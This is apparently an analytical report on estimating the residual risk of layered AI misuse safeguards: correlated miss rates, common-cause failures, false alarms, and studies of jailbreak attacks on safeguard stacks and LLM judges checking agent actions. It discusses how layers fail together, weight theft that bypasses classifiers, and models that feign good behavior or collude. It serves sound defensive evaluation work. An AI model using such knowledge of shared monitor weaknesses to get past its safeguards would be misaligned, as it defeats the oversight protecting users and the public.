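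A reviewer can tell which calculation applies by checking what happens to an attempt that a layer fails to flag. If another layer can still stop it, the reviewer multiplies the layers' miss rates to get the overall miss rate. If it goes straight through, an attempt is stopped only when every layer flags it, so the reviewer multiplies the catch rates to get the overall catch rate.

### How false alarms add up

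Developers have a good reason to use escalation even though it misses more. When any layer can block, a legitimate request has to get past all of them. If three layers wrongly block 1%, 1% and 2% of legitimate requests, and do so independently, the stack blocks

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 4.0%.

Under escalation, a harmless input is blocked only if both tiers wrongly flag it. If each tier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs and their mistakes were independent, together they would block only 0.01%.

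Overlap between layers weakens security but also reduces false alarms. The stack would block only 2% of legitimate requests if all three layers blocked the same ones. Layers that miss different attacks may catch more attacks together, but they may also wrongly block different people.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. With only the most cautious safeguard in place, 39% were refused. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once, compared with the 81% expected if refusals had been independent. But with all seven running together, 83% were refused, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, and the combined changes produced new refusals. The prompts were meant to look suspicious, and the unprotected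 model already refused 8% of them, so these figures overstate how often ordinary users would be refused.

A safeguard's false alarm rate, like its miss rate, depends on the kind of traffic it receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set several safeguards to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but one of these still blocked 26% of the harmless prompts.

Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests affects many people because nearly all traffic is legitimate. Suppose the 200 attempts in the running example involve 50 requests each, making 10,000 harmful requests a year alongside a billion legitimate ones. A stack that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests would block 10 million of them, or 1,000 for every harmful request. In the ChatGPT agent tests, 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged was acceptable, and the share would presumably be higher in ordinary traffic, where dangerous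 content is much rarer. OpenAI said it had prioritized recall and accepted that the system would sometimes prevent safe uses.

Safeguards interfere most with people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. It acknowledged that the safeguards also hinder legitimate users and let them retry blocked prompts on less capable models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), the standard version completed 1.5% of the security requests in one test, while a specialized version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95%. OpenAI offers the specialized version to authorized users for security research, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window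 narrows*.

### Measures that change another term

Authorized users face fewer effective layers than everyone else, so the calculation needs a separate line for them. Suppose one of the 200 malicious actors gets authorized access, perhaps with a stolen account, and no safeguard then stops them. That person adds 0.005 severe events a year, and the 199 others add 0.002, for a total of 0.007. If two get in, the total is 0.012, which exceeds the tolerance, so the vetting can let in at most one of the 200. This is a worst case, since authorized users may still face some limits. OpenAI's plan for trusted users of ChatGPT agent, for instance, kept the block on help with making weapons.

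The same method works for any group with its own miss rate. The developer calculates the risk from each group and adds the results. For example, users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk could form a separate group, because the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse them more often.

Identity checks mainly reduce the number of actors, which is a factor in the inherent risk. Turning away half of the 200 actors halves the inherent risk only if they were as dangerous as the rest. If the check stops only people who had no real chance of success, 100 actors remain, each with a 1% chance, and the inherent risk is still 1 severe event a year. A developer that counts the check as reducing risk must therefore re-estimate the success rate of the people who pass it.

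Bans reduce how many attempts a person can make, but less so if the person can return under another account. They usually depend on detection, so they don't stop someone whom both the classifiers and the reviewers miss.

### Routes that bypass every layer

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's classifiers and can often remove its refusals by further training. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, make the general point that a control does nothing for a failure path that does not pass through it. Even for the controls on one path, they multiply the effects only when these are roughly separable, and they model overlapping controls jointly. Each bypass route therefore needs its own term:

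residual risk = inherent risk × joint miss rate + yearly probability of a bypass × severe events expected after it

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights and shares them, after which all 200 attempts get full assistance and cause one severe event a year. Theft then adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 severe events a year, which uses up the whole tolerance even if the three layers never miss. To leave room for the 0.002 from ordinary misuse, the yearly chance of theft must be 0.8% or less. This calculation covers only the first year after a theft, but the risk continues because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

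Protecting the weights reduces the probability of theft, which better classifiers cannot do. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on access controls, monitoring and limits on data leaving its systems. For GPT-6 Astra, it also encrypted the saved copies of the model. Here too, multiplying the measures' failure rates requires conditional rates.

Harm may also begin without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* requires safeguards for two pathways to severe cyber harm, only one of which is malicious users. The GPT-6 Astra card covers harmful actions that result from misuse or from misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions. When a model is misaligned, there may be no suspicious user to ban and no harmful request for an input classifier to catch. The developer has to estimate the risk from misalignment separately, counting only safeguards that apply to the model's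 own actions.

Leaving misalignment aside, suppose that one malicious actor a year obtains authorized access and that the yearly chance of theft is 0.2%:

| Route | Calculation | Severe events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | 199 × 0.005 × 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Authorized access | 1 × 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Stolen weights | 0.002 × 1 | 0.002 |
| Total | | 0.009 |

The total is just within the tolerance of 0.01, and ordinary access accounts for less than a quarter of it. Cutting the three layers' joint miss rate by 90% would lower the total only to about 0.007, while closing the authorized route would lower it to about 0.004.

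## Calculating with layers that fail together

Ordinary access adds only 0.002 severe events a year to that total if the three layers miss attempts independently. A developer that cannot defend the independence assumption can still calculate a joint miss rate, or at least a limit on it. The methods for doing this differ in how much the developer must know about the way its layers fail.

### Limits that need no assumption

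Without an assumption about independence, the joint miss rate can be as high as the best layer's own miss rate, but no higher. In the running example, that limit is 10%, ten times what the tolerance allows. *SAGE* proves the limit from the fact that the attempts every layer misses are a subset of those the best layer misses.

Adding a layer lowers this limit only if the new layer misses a smaller share of attempts than the best existing one. A fourth layer that misses 15% of attempts would leave the limit at 10%.

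Testing two layers on the same attempts can also lower the limit. Suppose both classifiers miss the same 3% of attempts. Then at most 3% of attempts can get past all three layers. If the developer has good reason to think that refusal training fails independently of the classifiers, it can multiply 3% by refusal training's 20% failure rate to get 0.6%, which is within the tolerance. This calculation assumes independence only for refusal training, because the developer has measured the overlap between the classifiers, the two layers most likely to share a weakness.

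### Correlation between two layers

The *miss correlation* (φ) describes how far two layers' misses coincide. It is 0 if the layers are independent, positive if they tend to miss the same inputs, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

To see how φ affects the joint miss rate, score each layer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The two scores multiply to 1 only when both layers miss, so the average of their product is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂, the product of the two miss rates, gives the covariance of the scores. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives φ. Rearranged, this becomes

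joint miss rate of two layers = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the two classifiers, which each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. If refusal training fails independently of both, multiplying by 0.20 gives the rate for all three:

| φ between the classifiers | Both classifiers miss | All three layers miss | Severe events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.20% | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.56% | 0.0056 |
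| 0.44 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |

The risk in the example exceeds the tolerance once φ rises above 0.44. At that point, the output classifier misses half of what the input classifier missed, compared with 10% overall.

The same φ has a much larger effect on good layers than on poor ones. With φ at 0.1, a pair of equally good layers would perform as follows:

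| Each layer misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if φ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 101 |

A correlation that looks negligible can therefore ruin a calculation that relies on several excellent layers.

A φ below 1 can also hide complete overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of automated checks on the actions of AI agents, gives the highest possible φ for two layers with different miss rates. If p₁ is the smaller rate, it is

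φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

When the input classifier fails 10% of the time and refusal training fails 20% of the time, the maximum correlation between their failures is 0.67. At that value, refusal training misses everything the classifier misses, so it adds no protection. A reader who assumed the scale always runs to 1 would think refusal training still added some protection.

The identity also applies only to two layers that examine the same input. In a running system like Alotaibi and Ahmed's, some safeguards alter the prompt, so a φ measured on identical prompts may not describe that system.

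With three layers, the φ values for every pair do not determine the joint miss rate. Suppose all three values are zero. Then 1% of attempts get past both classifiers, and refusal training misses 20% of the attempts that each classifier misses. But refusal training could still miss every attempt that gets past both classifiers, if it does correspondingly better on attempts that only one classifier misses. The joint miss rate would then be 1%, five times the product of the three miss rates, even though every pair of layers is independent. Only a test that runs attempts through all three layers can rule this out.

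### A cause that disables every layer

Sometimes one event disables all the layers at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. For AI safeguards, it might be a configuration error that switches off every filter, or a new style of jailbreak that none of the training data covers. The *common-cause share* (γ) is the probability that a shared cause disables all layers on a given attempt. *SAGE* gives this bound:

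joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The proof splits the attempts into those the shared cause affects, a fraction γ, and the rest. At worst, every layer misses all the affected attempts, which contributes γ to the overall miss rate. The layers fail independently on the rest, which contributes (1 − γ) times the product of their miss rates. The bound is the sum of these two contributions. It is exact if the shared cause disables every layer, as in the definition of γ used here, and the true rate is lower if the cause only weakens some of them.

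In the running example the product is 0.002 and the required joint miss rate is 0.01, so

γ ≤ (0.01 − 0.002) / (1 − 0.002) = 0.8%

That is between one and two of the year's 200 attempts. Adding layers does not help much if γ is higher. Suppose it is 1% and the developer keeps adding independent layers that each miss 10%:

| Layers | Joint miss rate if γ = 0 | Joint miss rate if γ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
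| The original three | 0.2% | 1.198% |
| Four | 0.02% | 1.020% |
| Five | 0.002% | 1.002% |
| Six | 0.0002% | 1.0002% |

The left-hand figure falls tenfold with each layer, but the right-hand one always stays above 1%. *SAGE* concludes that once γ exceeds the required rate, the developer can meet that rate only by reducing γ, for instance by using layers that come from different vendors, were trained on different data, or examine different kinds of input.

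The miss rates in the formula are those that apply when the shared cause is absent, but an ordinary test of a layer may include some failures from that cause. Using the ordinary figures counts any such failures twice, though correcting this would raise the permitted γ only from 0.80% to 0.84%.

To claim with 95% confidence that γ is at most 0.8%, a tester would need 373 representative attempts with none getting past every layer. Showing directly that the joint miss rate is at most 1% takes only 299 such attempts, so the bound is more useful for deciding what to fix than for reducing the number of tests.

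The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost its backup power to a common cause in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators took over. Then a tsunami flooded the site and disabled all but one of them. Spare generators are a good defense against one generator breaking down. But multiplying the generators' individual breakdown rates would have made the loss of nearly all of them look practically impossible, because those rates left out the risk of a tsunami coming over the sea wall.

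### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have used a related number, the *beta factor* (β), since the 1970s. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes it as the probability that, if one of several components that do the same job fails (such as one of two cooling pumps), the others have also failed from a common cause.

The difference from γ lies in the denominator. γ is a fraction of all attempts, while β is a fraction of one component's failures. If a component fails on a fraction p of attempts, then

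γ = β × p

For a classifier that misses 10% of attempts, the permitted γ of 0.8% corresponds to a β of 8%. Mistaking this β for γ would overstate the shared failures tenfold. The beta factor also suits identical components better than mixed ones. A γ of 0.8% is 8% of the classifier's misses but only 4% of refusal training's, so a single β cannot describe both.

Littlewood cites engineering data, which he calls scanty, with values of β from 0.07 to 0.4. For a classifier with a 10% miss rate, these values would give a γ of 0.7% to 4% and a joint miss rate of 0.9% to 4.2%. The running example would pass only near the bottom of that range. These hardware data do not predict how AI safeguards behave, but they show that a γ below 0.8% would be good by the standards of another industry.

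Shared failures also mean that each component must be more reliable. Littlewood describes a system of three components that works as long as two of them do, and that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time with a realistic allowance for common causes.

Keeping β constant when components improve is another assumption. If a developer halves a classifier's miss rate and β stays the same, γ halves too. But if the extra training removes only failures unique to that classifier, γ stays the same and β doubles. Littlewood finds arguments for both possibilities but little hard evidence to decide between them. A developer that improves its layers therefore has to measure the shared failures again.

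### Inputs that are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if no single event disables them. Littlewood gives the example of two similar emergency pumps, one of which has just failed to start. Its failure suggests that conditions are unusually harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. For safeguards, a difficult input is the equivalent of harsh conditions.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for *N-version programming*. In this method, several teams write programs to the same specification without communicating, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Engineers had hoped that programs written this way would fail independently.

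The same mathematics applies to safeguards. Let θ(x) be the *difficulty* of input x, meaning the probability that a layer chosen at random from all those that developers might have built would miss it. Suppose two teams build their layers with no contact at all. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. On one particular input x, the two layers miss independently, so both miss with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
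2. Over all inputs, the joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)².
3. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance.

Therefore

joint miss rate of two layers = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the product that independence would give. A variance cannot be negative, so on average two separately built layers do worse than the product unless every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

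For example, suppose that layers miss 90% of inputs only 1% of the time, and miss the other 10% of inputs 91% of the time. The average miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10%

just as for the classifiers in the running example. The joint rates are

two layers: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%

three layers: 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ = 7.5%

If the layers failed independently, the joint miss rate would be 1% for two layers and 0.1% for three. But an input that the first layer misses is probably one of the hard ones, so the second layer misses it 83% of the time. Reaching a joint miss rate of 1% would take 25 such layers. If the running example's two classifiers behaved like this and refusal training failed independently of them, the joint miss rate would be 8.3% × 20%, or 1.7%, which is above the tolerance.

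This model contains the earlier ones as special cases. If every input has the same difficulty, the layers are independent. If a fraction γ of inputs has a difficulty of 100% and the rest are equally difficult, the model reduces to the common-cause formula. In the example just given, each new layer still has a 9% chance of catching a hard input, so the joint miss rate keeps falling, though very slowly.

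Dependence between layers can have a large effect even when the average miss rate is low. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every possible program is correct on the same 99% of inputs. A program chosen at random fails on 0.58% of inputs, and a pair of programs both fail on 0.37%, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures. Assuming independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.0034%, which is over a hundred times too low.

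Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a designer would need for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs, when each program failed on average twice in 10,000. They had no data on how difficulty varied across inputs, so they assumed a pattern they thought reasonable. Under that pattern the designer would need 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

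The model's main practical weakness is still missing data. To measure the difficulty of a single input, someone would have to build many separate layers and count how many miss it. The model's result is also an average over all the pairs of layers that teams might have built, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developing layers separately cannot justify multiplying their failure rates, and that an assessor must measure the combined system.

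Under this model, a high correlation φ does not by itself show that two layers share a flaw. Yang points out that difficulty alone can make independently built components fail together. Replacing one of the layers with a new one of the same kind may change nothing.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, mostly seniors and graduate students, wrote 27 programs to the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

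Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program. A program failed a case if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply this would have happened about 127 times. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

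Knight and Leveson's published counts also make it possible to work out how often a randomly chosen pair or trio would fail together. This is the relevant figure for safeguards that can each block an attempt:

| | Expected per million cases, if independent | Observed per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs both fail | 0.36 | 13 |
| Three programs all fail | 0.0002 | 1.1 |

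Adding a second program reduced failures more than fiftyfold, but multiplying the programs' failure rates would have predicted an almost 2,000-fold reduction. For three programs, the product is too low by a factor of about 7,000. The error grows with each layer because the remaining cases are increasingly ones that many programs get wrong.

The faults show how people who never met can make the same mistake. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Working at different universities did not prevent the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined, which appeared in programs from both. When asked which parts of the task were hardest,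 the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes them as calling it a small classroom exercise with inadequate testing and no proper development discipline. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own later study had produced different results.

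Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder test cases. They found no sign that the later UCLA study had tested independence. It had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same case because of different faults. Meanwhile, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs from another project and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

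The reply makes a stronger case about independence than about the value of N-version programming. Nobody had shown that better development would make failures independent, but Knight and Leveson had studied only one small problem and did not claim that the method was useless. Littlewood and colleagues note that majority-vote systems of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular combination.

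The dispute was partly about aircraft and other systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for such software. A required joint miss rate of 1% is much easier to test. The question has also become practical again for programmers, because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this.

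### Layers that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw on the same range of possible designs, so an input that is hard for one team's layer is equally hard for the other's. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the teams must use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). The joint miss rate is the average of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), which equals

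average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

With identical methods, the covariance is simply the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative. With different methods it can be negative, because the inputs that are hard for A may be easy for B. The layers then do better than independent ones. Suppose that each method again has 10% of inputs that it misses 91% of the time, but that the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap:

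| Inputs | Share of all inputs | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for A only | 10% | 91% | 1% | 0.91% |
| Hard for B only | 10% | 1% | 91% | 0.91% |
| Easy for both | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All inputs | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.19% |

Each layer alone still has a 10% miss rate, but the joint miss rate is 0.19%, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently and 8.3% when the same inputs are hard for both.

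This is possible in theory, but requiring teams to work differently doesn't guarantee it. Two methods can look very different and still be prone to fail on the same inputs. Airbus deliberately used different designs in the A320's flight control software, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, the aircraft's certification did not rely on that difference.

The joint miss rate depends on how many of the hard inputs are hard for both layers. In this example it is 0.19% plus 0.081 percentage points for every 1% of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B. The pair does better than two independent layers would only while this overlap is below 10%. The system in the running example stays within its tolerance up to an overlap of about 59% if A and B are its two classifiers, refusal training fails independently of them, and attackers do not concentrate on the shared hard inputs.

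## Testing whether the layers of an AI system fail independently

If its layers otherwise fail independently, the running example stays within its tolerance with a common-cause share of up to 0.8%, or with a correlation φ of up to 0.44 between the two classifiers' misses. Before running any test, a developer can look for signs that the layers might fail together by listing what they have in common. The list doesn't show how often they fail together, so the developer then has to run them on the same inputs.

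### What the layers have in common

| What the layers may share | How it can mislead or cause joint failure | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Every layer inherits the same gaps in understanding | The exact model and version behind each layer |
| Training data | An attack missing from the data is new to every layer | Where each layer's harmful examples came from |
| Written policy | A harm that the policy omits is acceptable to every layer | Which document defines harm for each layer |
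| Vendor | One faulty update reaches several layers | Who supplies and updates each layer |
| Infrastructure | One configuration error switches off several filters | What happens to a request when a filter does not respond |
| Staff | One mistaken belief or stolen account affects several layers | Who can change or disable each layer |
| Test contractor | One gap in the tests makes every miss rate look too low | Who wrote the test attempts and who graded them |

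A shared test contractor can make all the layers' measured miss rates wrong in the same direction, even though it does not make the layers themselves fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem with the language model that graded their attacks. It refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and another grader classified 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting the ungraded responses as failed attacks would have made most of the safeguards look 7 to 9 percentage points better.

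For infrastructure failures, the length of outages gives a rough estimate of the share of attempts missed. If attempts arrive evenly through the year and one error disables all three layers, the 0.8% limit allows about three days of failure a year. A filter outage would probably leave refusal training working, because the refusals come from the main model. The system would then miss 20% of attempts during the outage instead of all of them, so the classifiers could be down for about 15 days a year. Both figures are too high if attackers notice the outage and rush to use it.

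Most rows have no such number. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) suggests a cautious default for a proposed system in which several AI validators vote on changes that AI agents want to make to cloud infrastructure. Without stronger evidence, the system treats validators from the same model family as highly correlated, up to perfect correlation. If the running example's two classifiers came from one base model, this rule could count them as a single layer. The joint miss rate would then be 10% × 20%, or 2%, which is twice what the tolerance allows, and the developer would need test results to claim a lower rate.

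Published descriptions sometimes give enough detail to fill in part of the checklist. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic system with an input classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and an output classifier based on a smaller internal model. The base models differ, but Anthropic trained both classifiers on synthetic data using a "constitution", a written policy that here covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A dangerous topic missing from that policy would probably get past both classifiers.

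Some dependencies are undocumented. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer. On the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each reply. A developer that believes it is using two different models should therefore log which model produced each reply.

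### Comparing techniques by the conditions that defeat them

Shared parts matter only when they lead to shared failures, so Dung and Mai started with the failures. They asked which of seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely might fail under each of seven conditions.

Learning from human feedback and learning from AI feedback both train a model on judgments of its answers. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains the systems on the result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

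| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept what the technique costs | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
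| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models draw dangerous lessons from safety training | All except Scientist AI | |

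Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization fit most easily into current training methods, but they also overlap the most, sharing five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition might make both fail. But nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general model, let alone that developers can combine the two.

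All of this rests on judgment rather than measurement. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and their discussion does not always match their table. For example, they suggest in the discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as avoiding both. The overlap between the three feedback-based techniques doesn't depend on those entries.

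The number of shared conditions is also a poor measure of risk, because a single likely condition can matter more than five remote ones. A developer can make a similar table for its own layers and add a probability to each row. Suppose that in the running example 0.5% of attempts involve a harm that the written policy omits, which defeats all three layers, and another 1% arrive while both classifiers are down. If the layers otherwise fail independently, the joint miss rate is

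0.005 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.985 × 0.002 = 0.9%

which is just within the required 1%. The probabilities are still guesses, but a reviewer can now challenge each one separately.

### Using an unprotected model as the baseline

Two layers may miss the same attempts because they share a flaw, or because those attempts are hard for any layer to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to tell these explanations apart by running the same automated attack three times on Vicuna-7B with no safeguards. Each run started from a different random point, and they recorded which of 100 harmful behaviors it elicited.

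The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. With about 74 successes in each run, this means roughly 67 behaviors succeeded both times, compared with 55 if the runs had been independent. The runs had no safeguards that could share a flaw, so the correlation came from the behaviors, the attack and the grading.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked each of their seven safeguards separately. Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, left 15 pairs of safeguards, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because two attacks on an unprotected model also tend to succeed together, with a baseline correlation of 0.62. Only five pairs exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The experiment therefore could not show that any pair of safeguards failed together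 more than the baseline.

The safeguards were not independent, since independence would have given correlations near 0. But much of their overlap seems to come from some behaviors being harder to elicit than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each behavior succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The same adjustment reduced the average correlation only from 0.29 to 0.19, so the role of difficulty depends on the model. The baseline was also much less stable. The first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded. A tester who had stopped after two runs would have found no pair above the baseline, but only by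 chance.

Those correlations describe which behaviors were vulnerable when the attacker could write a new prompt for each safeguard. To see whether safeguards miss the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave all seven the same 800 prompts. On Vicuna-7B, two of the safeguards blocked none of the prompts at the chosen settings, so their misses had a correlation of exactly 1 even though they had no particular flaw in common.

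Blocking many prompts could be just as misleading. On Llama-2, one safeguard blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its results were almost the same as the unprotected model's. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model whenever testers compare safeguards on the same inputs.

On Vicuna-7B, attacks succeeded more often against the six combined safeguards than would be expected from the results of attacking each one separately. The same was true of every combination in which attacks succeeded often enough for a comparison. On Llama-2, for instance, six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, although all six had failed separately on only 1.3% of behaviors. The separate results already reflected the overlap between safeguards, so the gap must have had other causes. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interactions between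 the safeguards, which tests of one safeguard at a time can't detect.

### Rules and language models as checks on agents

Yang found that miss rates multiply for one kind of pair of checks but not for another. The study tested checks on AI agents, which act through tools and can, for example, delete a database with one command. It used 1,119 labelled actions, of which a good check should block 560. Of the five checks, one was a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four were LLM judges, which are language models that read a proposed action and give a verdict.

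| Pair | Separate miss rates | Product | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Yang expresses such results as *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Each of these imaginary layers has a miss rate g, the geometric mean of the real miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of their product. Then

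multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds only about a third of what an independent one would. For the rules and the judge, g is 11.9% and the result is about 2.1, so the pair did slightly better than two independent layers would.

The scale's minimum can be above 1. If one layer misses 10% and another misses 20%, including everything the first one missed, the formula gives 1.18 even though the second layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each result.

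If an action counts as stopped only when a check blocked it outright, each pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and each pairing of the rules with a judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only about 1.7 layers. Adding the rules raised that to 2.8, but that figure rests on just two actions that got past all five checks. Using judges from different vendors did not help much either, as a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth 1.26 layers.

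If refusal training fails independently of the two classifiers in the running example, the classifiers can jointly miss at most 5% of attempts, so they must be worth at least 1.3 layers. The results for pairs of judges fall above and below that threshold. At 1.22 layers the three safeguards would jointly miss 1.2% of attempts, and at 1.44 they would miss 0.7%. Yang's judges did a different job, so these figures don't predict how the classifiers would perform, but they show that a small difference in the number of layers can determine whether the example stays within its limit.

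A check's accuracy on its own turned out to be a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added various checks to each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that only the new check blocked:

| Added check | Miss rate alone | Extra catches, total for the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
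| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 blocked patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added no catches to any group, because the judges already caught the same actions. The rules and the fourth judge had similar miss rates, but the rules added about four times as many catches as the judge did. Even the 50-pattern list, which missed most dangerous actions, caught a few that the judges let through. A developer that reports only a layer's improved solo miss rate may therefore not have reduced the joint miss rate at all.

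The results also depended on how escalations were scored. One judge answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, leaving the decision to a person. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions, and that counting escalations as catches favored the judge that escalated most. That judge appeared to catch 21 actions that the other three missed, but eight of those catches were escalations.

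The value of an escalation depends on what the reviewer does with it. If human reviewers missed 20% of the 47 escalated actions, the judge and reviewers together would miss the judge's 8 outright failures plus about 9 more, or roughly 3% of the total. If nobody reviews escalations, the miss rate is 9.8%.

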